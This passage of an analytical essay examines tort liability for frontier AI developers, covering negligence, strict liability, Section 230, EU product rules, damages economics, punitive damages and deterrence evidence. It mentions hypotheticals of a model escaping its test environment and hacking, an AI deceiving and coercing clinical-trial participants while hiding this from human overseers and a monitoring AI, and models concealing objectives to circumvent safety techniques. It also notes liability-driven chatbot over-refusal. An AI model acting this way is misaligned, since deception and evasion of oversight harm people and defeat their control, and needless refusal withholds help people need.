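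Product liability's limited scope is a more serious problem. It covers only products that a company sells or distributes commercially, so it does not apply to the careless development case, in which the company had not released the model. It also does not cover a dangerous model that someone steals from the developer. Ordinary negligence covers both cases.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals, carry strict liability because they remain dangerous even when people are careful. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Frontier AI development resembles these activities in some ways. Few companies do it, the risks could be very large, and nobody can fully predict what a new model will do.

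Weil argues that negligence fails in this situation because a court cannot fault a developer for omitting a precaution that nobody knew how to take. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, giving it a reason to reconsider releasing the model. Ramakrishnan answers that negligence can also cover the decision to release. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court recognized that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it could not have prevented its model's dangerous behavior would be admitting that it had released the model anyway.

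Strict liability can also restrict useful services. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will probably make the chatbot refuse many people who need the information. Weil proposes subsidizing AI's public benefits separately, but a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse each risky question. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, would avoid most of this problem, but courts would have to draw difficult lines, for example between carrying out cyberattacks and finding flaws in code, which defenders also need to do.

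Existing law is mostly against extending this kind of strict liability to frontier AI. Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they generally refuse to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous goods, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. The reasoning about sellers does not fit the careless development case, because the company still had the model and the worm escaped from the company's own test environment. That is more like a tiger escaping from its cage than like the sale of a gun. If courts ever do extend the doctrine to frontier AI, escapes would be a natural place to start.

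### Free speech and Section 230

A developer can also argue that the First Amendment protects what its model writes. Courts have long been reluctant to impose liability for the content of publications. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable for the book's errors. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, though that publisher had conceded it intended to help criminals.

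The *Garcia* ruling left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. If higher courts decide that it is, a free-speech defense would be strongest against claims about information and advice, including some misuse cases. It would have little force against claims about a model's actions, such as emptying a bank account. Because the defense is constitutional, a legislature could not remove it by passing a liability statute.

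Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act offers narrower protection. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a social network is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer will find it hard to argue that the words came from someone else. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that the statute would not protect AI-generated content. A developer has a better argument when its chatbot only quotes a website.

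Section 230 also does not protect a service from every claim about its own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, alleging that it had encouraged the reckless driving that killed their sons. A federal appeals court let the case continue because the claim concerned Snap's design rather than anything a user had posted.

### Blaming the AI: California's AB 316

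Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Two business groups had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence, and Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified that it would not.

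In the autonomous misbehavior case, then, the developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the hacking, which is a stronger defense.

The law's practical effect is probably small. In its analysis, *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument. Air Canada made a similar argument to a Canadian tribunal, claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 to a passenger the chatbot had misinformed.

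### The European Union's new product rules

The EU has settled by statute what American courts are deciding case by case. Its revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and, as Covington (2025) explains, covers software and AI. It also helps claimants prove their claims.

- A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
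- A court can presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that they are likely.

The presumptions address the opacity of AI models more directly than American negligence law does, and the defendant can still rebut them. But the directive compensates only natural persons and does not cover pure economic loss, so it would do little for businesses that a worm attacked or customers whose money a model stole. It is better suited to injuries from chatbots, since it covers medically recognized psychological harm. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

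The new rules apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. The original wording would have started them a day later, but a corrigendum in the *Official Journal of the European Union* (2026) fixed this in May. Models that reached the market before that date stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update can count as a new product.

Member states have to write the rules into national law by the same date. The Irish government expected to meet the deadline, according to the law firm William Fry. If another country misses it, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the EU directive against a private company until that country has adopted it.

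In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so claims outside the product rules still depend on each country's own law.

### How standards and safety policies become evidence

Jurors need a benchmark for a developer's conduct, and much of it comes from the industry. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a failure to follow safety standards or common practice as strong evidence of negligence. Violating a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred can prove negligence conclusively. Following the rules helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win unless a legislature says it does.

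A developer's own publications can serve the same purpose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish or adopt safety plans covering severe risks, including models that commit serious crimes without human supervision. If a company promises in its plan to test for autonomous hacking and then skips the test, the plan helps prove that the danger was foreseeable and that the company knew of a reasonable precaution. The same documents can also help the defense. In the Raine case, OpenAI has pointed to its pre-release testing and its published safety scorecard.

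If every developer tests too little, common practice will be a poor guide to reasonable care. American courts faced this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Radios would have brought them the weather forecast, but few tug companies had installed them. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, writing that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A court could say the same of frontier developers, but only if someone could show which precaution they had failed to take.

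## How strongly damages deter, and where deterrence stops

Fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand returned to the question of which precautions a careful company takes. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose and sunk while nobody was aboard to look after it. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

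B < P × L

The Hand formula compares a precaution's cost with the expected harm from an accident. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the cost should be compared with the reduction in expected harm. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to lower the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 percent to 3 percent. Expected harm falls by $2 million, so a careful company spends the money. If another $1 million would lower the chance only from 3 percent to 2.5 percent, it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, and the company can reasonably stop.

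In theory, liability leads companies to spend the right amount on care, stopping when one more dollar would prevent only one dollar of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the conditions for this result: companies are uninsured, rational and fully informed, markets work properly, and courts apply the law as intended. The company must also be able to pay.

### What a developer expects to pay

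A company that considers only its own money compares the cost of a precaution with the liability it expects to avoid. If the precaution lowers the chance of an accident by Δp, the saving is

Δp × q × min(D, A) / (1 + r)^t

Here q is the chance that a court will hold the company liable, D is the damages, and A is the most the company can lose. The last part discounts the payment at a yearly rate r because it comes t years later.

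Suppose a developer can spend $2 billion on a safety measure that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The measure reduces expected harm by $5 billion, so it easily passes the Hand formula. But the developer has only $131 billion. Even if it is certain to be held liable, the measure reduces its expected liability by only 0.5 percent of $131 billion, or $0.655 billion. If it would pay damages five years after the accident, about as long as the Meta case took, and it discounts at 10 percent a year, that saving is worth about $0.41 billion today. The developer therefore declines to spend the $2 billion, although the measure is worth $5 billion to society.

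### How much developers can pay

The $131 billion is what Anthropic had on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. The two may count different kinds of investment, but the developer in the example would decline with either amount.

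Anthropic's later share sale, on November 19, raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says they were also selling shares and the company would receive nothing from those sales. Anthropic therefore had at most about $212 billion after the sale, ignoring what it earned and spent in the meantime.

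Market value changes the result much more. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) puts Anthropic's debut value at $1.5 trillion, and CBS News reports that it briefly passed $2 trillion that day. If a judgment bankrupts a company, shareholders can lose the full value of their shares, including expected future profits. Managers who act for shareholders should therefore count more than the company's cash as at risk. The table shows how much the $2 billion measure would save the developer under different assumptions, in billions of dollars.

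| What the developer could lose | Certain liability, paid at once | Certain liability, paid after five years | 50% chance of liability, paid after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $122 billion | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| $131 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| $212 billion | 1.06 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| $1 trillion or more | 5.00 | 3.10 | 1.55 |

A developer that could lose the full $1 trillion would buy the measure if it were sure to be liable, but not if it had a 50 percent chance of escaping liability and five years to pay. Delay and uncertain proof can therefore defeat deterrence even when the company can afford the damages.

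Market value is also a less reliable deterrent than the bottom row suggests. Anthropic's free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was about $3.45 billion, by Tully's calculation, so most of its value depends on profits it has not yet made. A catastrophe could destroy much of that value by driving away customers and investors, even without a court judgment. Fear of that loss may make managers more careful, but liability adds less deterrence if the shares would be nearly worthless anyway.

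The victims could not collect the market value either, because few investors would buy new shares in a company that owed $1 trillion. They would also compete with other creditors. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. If suppliers could claim the full $441 billion of non-cancellable contracts in a bankruptcy, and the money were divided in proportion to claims, victims owed $1 trillion would receive about $91 billion of the $131 billion. This would reduce their compensation but not deterrence, since the company loses everything either way.

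For accidents that lead to judgments of about $20 billion, the largest developers have enough at stake for damages to deter them, though smaller ones may not. Trout used figures from the first half of 2025 to assess which developers could survive a judgment of that size, which is near the limit of what insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many startups could not. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was a doubtful case, but developers' finances change quickly, and it could now pay $20 billion from its cash.

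### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe. The economist Steven Shavell explained that such a company will disregard any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this point to small companies selling AI legal services. A company with $131 billion is also judgment-proof if it can cause a $1 trillion loss.

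The problem is worst for precautions that limit the size of a disaster. Suppose the developer could halve the loss from $1 trillion to $500 billion while its probability stayed at 1 percent. Society would again gain $5 billion, but the developer would gain nothing, because it would lose the same $131 billion either way. As Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a company facing certain bankruptcy has no financial reason to limit further harm. Control engineers call this saturation, as when a boiler already running at full power cannot respond to a colder room.

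Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives two benchmarks for very large losses. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion would have covered the damage from Katrina but less than 1 percent of the cost of the pandemic.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes three kinds of harm for which victims cannot collect damages. A million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible, a larger disaster could stop the courts from working, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. After a bankruptcy, other developers can at least see what happened and take more care, but no correction follows if the courts or humanity are gone.

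Limited assets can also make a company more careful. The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed that spending on safety uses money that victims might otherwise have received, so a company close to bankruptcy spends partly at their expense. This makes care cheaper for the company and could even lead it to take too much care. As Trout notes, the effect is tiny for rare disasters. In the example, the developer still has a 0.5 percent chance of losing everything after it buys the measure, so the $2 billion effectively costs it 0.5 percent less. The $10 million saving is far too small to change its decision.

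The evidence for the judgment-proof problem comes from other industries. Trout cites research on long-term industrial hazards (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) and on oil and gas drilling (Boomhower, 2019) as strong evidence that companies take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose. But Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that this is the main problem with large AI developers. Shavell's model covers only the money a company has now, and leaves out future profits and everything else its leaders care about. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and that competition and overconfidence matter more.

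That argument is persuasive for a $20 billion judgment, but it does not address a $1 trillion loss, which exceeds what any developer could pay. And if $80 billion of extra exposure would hardly change what a developer's leaders do, damages may be a weak deterrent even when the company can pay them.

### Weil's punitive damages

Raising the damages for a catastrophe does not help if the company already cannot pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) instead proposes collecting punitive damages earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer has taken a much larger risk. These damages would cover the expected cost of disasters too large to insure.

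*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages total $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

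Because plaintiffs may have suffered different injuries, Weil also provides a formula for dividing the money among them in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × CP/CT × EP/EA

- N is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that would be too large to compensate in practice.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
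- CT is the total expected harm from the conduct that courts can compensate.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the harms that courts can compensate.

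In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, CP/CT is 1/100 and every plaintiff has the same elasticity, so each receives $20 million. Now suppose there are only two plaintiffs, who each lost $5 million. The system deceived the first, whose elasticity is 1, and an ordinary software bug injured the second, whose elasticity is 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so the first plaintiff, whose injury is more closely connected to the catastrophic risk, receives about $1.67 billion and the second about $0.33 billion.

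Punitive damages would be an enormous windfall for plaintiffs. Weil's paper discusses sending part of them to an AI safety fund, which would not change what the developer pays.

N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that experts identify the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each one and how likely it would be to do it. The total expected harm is a minimum, because the experts may have missed some ways. The jury should use the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or deployed the system, and should not raise that estimate merely because an accident followed.

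CT is easier to measure. Weil expects the developer to withdraw a system after such an accident, so a jury can mostly use the harm already done. But this shortcut makes damages too low if the accident was unlikely. Suppose the injuries in the clinical trial had only a one-in-ten chance of happening. If the developer would owe $2 billion in punitive damages after those injuries, its expected payment when it deployed the system would be only $200 million. A jury that used the expected harm would set CT at $1 million and award $20 billion in total, which would raise the expected payment to the full $2 billion.

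### Legal obstacles and noisy estimates

Weil concedes that current law would block most such awards. Courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and plaintiffs could seldom prove either in AI harm cases. Courts also worry that a very large award denies the defendant due process. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times compensatory damages would be constitutional, and the ratio in the clinical trial is 200 to 1.

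Some precedent supports large punitive awards. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on compensatory damages of only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. State courts or legislatures could remove the malice requirement. Weil prefers legislation because developers would know the rule before the first accident, but a statute cannot override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

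Trout (2024) adds practical objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Smaller harms that reliably accompany an uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of that risk would vary widely and miss much of the available information, so developers would get a very noisy signal about what to fix, and some might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

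On AXRP, Weil answers the point about noise by saying that juries need only be roughly right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Weil adds that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and must do so before a failure has provided any evidence. Both answers are reasonable, but a company facing a $2 billion award will hire experts to argue that N was close to zero, and injured people may not be able to hire equally good ones. Juries' estimates would then be too low on average as well as noisy.

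### Suppressing small incidents

Punitive damages of this kind could encourage a developer to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. For example, the developer could train a model not to deceive people in clinical trials without making it any more honest elsewhere.

Weil's reply depends on the formula, under which a measure that reduces CT but not N lowers the developer's compensatory damages but not its expected punitive damages, because each remaining plaintiff receives a larger share. If only one participant in the clinical trial had been injured, that person would receive the whole $2 billion. The developer can lower its expected punitive damages only by reducing the catastrophic risk.

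Weil acknowledges an exception to the reply, which is that a developer that eliminates the compensable harm entirely pays no punitive damages. Cutting injuries from 100 to one saves the developer only $9.9 million in compensatory damages, but preventing the last one saves more than $2 billion. The developer therefore has a very strong incentive to prevent the last injury, or to keep the victim from learning its cause.

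The developer's ability to pay creates a second gap. As small accidents become less likely, each award has to grow to keep the expected payment at $2 billion. If the chance of one falls below about 1.5 percent, the award would have to exceed $131 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil gives a similar limit based on near misses. If 1,000 occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a loss 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount, but if only ten occur, they can cover only ten times that amount. Even a developer that could pay $131 billion after each of ten near misses would pay $1.31 trillion in total, far less than the cost of the pandemic.

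Where courts draw the line between insurable and uninsurable harm also matters. Weil's paper used $1 trillion, but he said on AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion and suggested starting near that level. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could strain to cover losses in the low tens of billions. A line at $1 trillion would leave a large gap, because punitive damages would not account for the risk of a $500 billion loss, which no developer could pay from its cash.

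Some risks would fall outside any version of the proposal. For example, Meta could publish a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, leading OpenAI to rush out a dangerous model. Weil accepts that no court would hold Meta liable for the resulting harm, and suggests some direct regulation of published models may be necessary.

### Shared residual liability

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, which collect money from the remaining insurers to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

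In the earlier example, the responsible developer pays $131 billion of the $1 trillion loss and the others owe the remaining $869 billion. Assume for now that they could pay it. The $2 billion safety measure would then reduce their combined expected liability by about $4.3 billion, before any discount for delay, so they would have good reason to demand the measure or even pay for it. Including the responsible developer's saving of $0.655 billion, the industry would save the full $5 billion that society gains.

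The other developers would have to cooperate, however. A developer with a 20 percent share would save about $0.87 billion, too little to justify paying the $2 billion alone. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share safety technology, and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests that the law include an exemption to make sure.

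Sharing liability can also create moral hazard, as insurance does, because competitors would pay part of the cost. Under Friedman's preferred solution, competitors pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. But that developer might have been close to an important advance in safety, and a less careful company or a foreign competitor might acquire its staff and technology. The law could instead have competitors start paying at a fixed dollar threshold or when an official decides, and make the responsible developer repay them over time.

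Friedman also observes that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears whatever a judgment-proof developer cannot pay. The proposal's main attraction is that it would move that cost to competitors, which understand the technology and have some ability to influence one another. But a developer may know little about a competitor's unreleased models, which competitors have commercial reasons to keep secret.

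The proposed formula for the shares also fails to account for how careful a developer is, since computing power, model size and revenue measure only its size. A developer that doubled its safety spending would owe the same share unless the formula also included some measure of care.

The assumption that the other developers could pay $869 billion is also doubtful. Five or six companies with $131 billion each could pay less than $800 billion in total, which is not enough for the $1 trillion loss and under 5 percent of the cost of the pandemic. An AI catastrophe would probably also reduce the value of every AI company just when they had to raise the money. As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme has little effect if courts seldom find the first developer liable, because the others then have no liability to share.

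## How expected liability affects release decisions

Damages can prevent a first injury only if the developer anticipates them. A company that expects lawsuits may add a safeguard, remove a feature or postpone a release before anyone gets hurt. This feedforward effect of liability avoids the years of delay in the courts, but it depends on a good forecast and on managers acting on it.

### From forecast to decision

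Suppose a developer plans to release a newly trained model next month. Its lawyers estimate which harms could lead to lawsuits, how likely the company would be to lose and how much it would pay. Internal reviewers weigh that estimate against the safety tests and the commercial plans. They recommend releasing the model, restricting it or testing it further, and executives then decide.

Lawyers' estimates of liability are least reliable for new kinds of harm. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Megan Garcia had not yet sued Character Technologies, and Judge Conway's ruling in her case was a year away. An OpenAI lawyer worried about suicides would have had little to cite. Today that lawyer could cite more than a dozen complaints, but a lawyer worried about a model that helps design a pathogen still has little to cite.

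Ramakrishnan thinks that when an accident could bankrupt the company, negligence gives lawyers in the internal review a more persuasive argument to make to executives than strict liability does. A general counsel can say that matching or exceeding the industry's best practice might convince a jury that the company was careful, and so save it from bankruptcy. Under strict liability the company would go bankrupt however careful it had been, so executives may leave more decisions to businesspeople and programmers. This advantage applies only to enormous losses, because strict liability also rewards precautions that make an accident less likely if the company could afford to pay for it.

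Executives can also overrule good advice. Adam Raine's parents allege that Sam Altman moved GPT-4o's launch to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by one day. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, and no jury has decided who is right.

Competition can lead a developer to release a model early even when it forecasts the risk accurately. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, reducing expected harm by $400 million. The delay would cost the developer $250 million in profit, mostly because customers would go to a rival that did not wait. If the developer has a 50 percent chance of losing in court, would pay five years later and discounts at 10 percent a year, the extra testing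 reduces its expected liability by only about $124 million in present value. It therefore releases the model now, although it would wait if it were certain to pay at once. The $250 million is a small sum for a large developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which makes $250 million less than 5 percent of a month's revenue.

Managers who are overconfident that the model is already safe may think the tests would lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, which further reduces the saving they expect, to about $12 million. Managers who expect to leave within five years may not count the saving at all. Character.AI's founders, for instance, had left before Garcia sued them.

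### What AI companies have changed

OpenAI's parental controls are the best candidate for a change that a lawsuit caused. OpenAI promised them a week after the Raine complaint. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI in September 2025, after that promise, so its demand could at most have affected how quickly the company delivered the controls. They came too late for the Raine family but served as a precaution for families not yet harmed.

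Bad publicity may explain the promise as well as expected damages do. In August 2025, about two weeks after Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, the company restricted what the chatbots could discuss with teenagers. Meta was already defending the states' child-safety case, but it made this change in response to the news story and angry senators. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than the financial losses did. If that also holds for AI, a widely reported complaint may deter developers more than a large judgment that few people notice.

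Regulators' investigations make a developer's later changes even harder to attribute to expected liability. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general were investigating the company's user safety, data practices and child protection just after it filed confidentially to sell shares. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and already had protective measures in place (AsiaOne, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). If OpenAI strengthens those measures now, it will probably be trying to satisfy the states, reassure investors and limit its liability in the private suits.

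Companies sometimes hold back models without mentioning liability. In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse, and published the full model in November. Chatbot injury suits were still years away, so ethics or reputation explains this better than liability does. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights. Altman said it needed more safety tests and that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. The *Garcia* ruling was less than two months old, but nothing public shows whether it influenced the decision. Government pressure is clearer in other cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June to argue against an export control, so fear of lawsuits does not explain that restriction.

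According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic states in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing, and warns that this could hurt its competitive position. The filing lists liability, regulatory costs and lost trust among the consequences of a severe incident. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. It could therefore delay a release on ethical grounds even if it expected no lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that the company does not plan to slow development on its own.

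Statements like these are weak evidence about releases, because a prospectus is itself a legal precaution. Investors can sue a company that hid an important risk, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page document covers risks, and cites an expert on share offerings who says sprawling lists are common. The filing does show that expected liability to shareholders affects what a company discloses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning that Anthropic's models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. An injured user could quote that passage to show that the company had foreseen the danger.

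### Evidence from other fields

Researchers have studied whether liability deters risky behavior for much longer in medicine, driving and manufacturing than in AI, and have often failed to find that it does. Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to do risky things, such as letting houseguests use a boat without life jackets. They randomly assigned students to be told that there were no legal consequences, that they could face a criminal fine, that they could be sued, or nothing about the law. The threat of a criminal fine made students much less willing to take the risks, but the threat of a lawsuit had no significant effect.

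The wording may explain part of that result. The law professor John Goldberg pointed out in a 2013 review for the online journal Jotwell that the lawsuit version told students there were no "laws or rules against" the activity. Some may have concluded that it was acceptable as long as they paid for any injuries. The experiment is also a poor guide to how a frontier developer would behave, because the students were answering hypothetical questions with no money at stake and no lawyers to advise them.

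Laboratory experiments with real payoffs are a little more informative. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) describes a game in which players could claim damages from others who had harmed them. Damages equal to the harm did not stop cooperation from deteriorating. Damages helped only when a claim was likely enough to succeed or when the experimenters tripled the amount. *Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) reports experiments with more than 200 people, which found that making a group liable for a shared harm could encourage people to cause it and to involve as many others as possible. This could matter if several developers' models contribute to the same cyberattack and each company expects to pay only a fraction of the damages.

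Van Rooij and Brownlee also surveyed reviews of research outside the laboratory, and found clear evidence of deterrence in only one field.

| Field | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical malpractice | Quality of care with and without caps on damages for pain and other non-economic harm | Six of eight studies found no link; two found effects on particular patients or complications |
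| Car accidents | Fatal accidents under ordinary liability and under no-fault insurance, which pays victims without making the driver liable | Six studies found 2 to 15 percent more fatal accidents under no-fault insurance; five found no effect |
| Company directors | Decisions by directors with more or less insurance against shareholders' lawsuits | Seven studies found that better-insured directors took more risks or acted more opportunistically |
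| Products | Liability and injuries, in research up to 1992 | Two studies with mixed findings |

The weak results for medicine may reflect how rarely patients sue. Only 2 to 3 percent of victims of negligent medical errors file a claim, and about half of those receive money. A negligent doctor therefore has a 1 to 1.5 percent chance of paying. Studies of crime suggest that punishment starts to deter only when its probability reaches 25 to 40 percent, depending on the crime. Families who find a chatbot's messages on a dead child's phone probably sue more often than patients do, but people who never learn that AI contributed to their injury cannot sue.

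Liability could also influence a developer more than it does a doctor. A developer can improve a model once for millions of users, while a doctor has to be careful with every patient, so each dollar the developer spends on care can prevent much more harm. The malpractice studies also mostly examined the effects of legislatures reducing liability, so they provide little evidence about an industry facing its first large wave of lawsuits.

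Malpractice research also suggests that liability can encourage excessive caution. In a 2019 review of 37 studies, caps on damages for non-economic harm were associated with less defensive medicine, meaning tests and procedures that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from liability. An AI developer might similarly protect itself by making its chatbot refuse to discuss medicines with anyone.

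The evidence about directors looks encouraging because they make the kind of decision that matters here, but they faced suits over shareholders' money, while an injured user normally sues the company. It is also unclear whether insurance leads directors to take more risks, because those who already plan to take risks may buy more of it. One of the studies, of 72 companies that went public between 1992 and 1996, found that those with more coverage had worse share prices three years later. It attributed this to managers knowingly selling overvalued shares. The extra insurance may therefore have been a result of the managers' plans as much as a cause of them.

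The closest evidence on release decisions comes from research on product liability. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, used American data from 1980 to 1984 and found that liability costs raised manufacturers' research intensity by 15 percent at the sample average, while very high liability costs reduced innovation. The result suggests that moderate liability leads companies to redesign products rather than abandon them. However, research spending is not a measure of safety, and a frontier developer already spends most of its money on research.

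Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that medical device companies introduced fewer new products after lawsuits. Companies that sold the same type of device but had not been sued also held back, so a lawsuit against one frontier developer could also restrain its rivals. The device companies did not slow their patenting, so the lawsuits seem to have affected what they sold more than what they invented. A frontier developer that reacted in the same way would release fewer models but keep training them, which would not prevent a model from escaping during testing.

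Liability can also restrain companies through their suppliers. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after a sudden rise in liability risk for the American companies that supplied polymers for them. If cloud providers faced similar risks, they might refuse to run dangerous models. However, neither study of medical devices shows that the missing products were the dangerous ones, and patients may have lost useful implants.

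### The incentive not to look

Expected liability can also discourage a company from learning about its models' dangers. Before a test, a developer can truthfully say it did not know of a problem. If the test finds one, the results may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that a self-interested company may therefore avoid the test, fail to follow up a worrying result or keep it secret. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive for decades.

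Ramakrishnan considers this especially harmful in AI because developers have most of the expertise, and society relies on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands. Regulators also push makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products to test what they sell, while AI developers face much less of this pressure. The safety plans that California and New York now require reduce this difference somewhat.

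Managers who want to avoid creating evidence may still run a test but ask engineers to discuss bad results in person instead of by email, or to send them first to the company's lawyers in the hope that attorney-client privilege will keep the discussion out of court. Either practice could keep a warning from the engineers who need it. However, American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, so a company has less reason to leave a known flaw in place after an accident.

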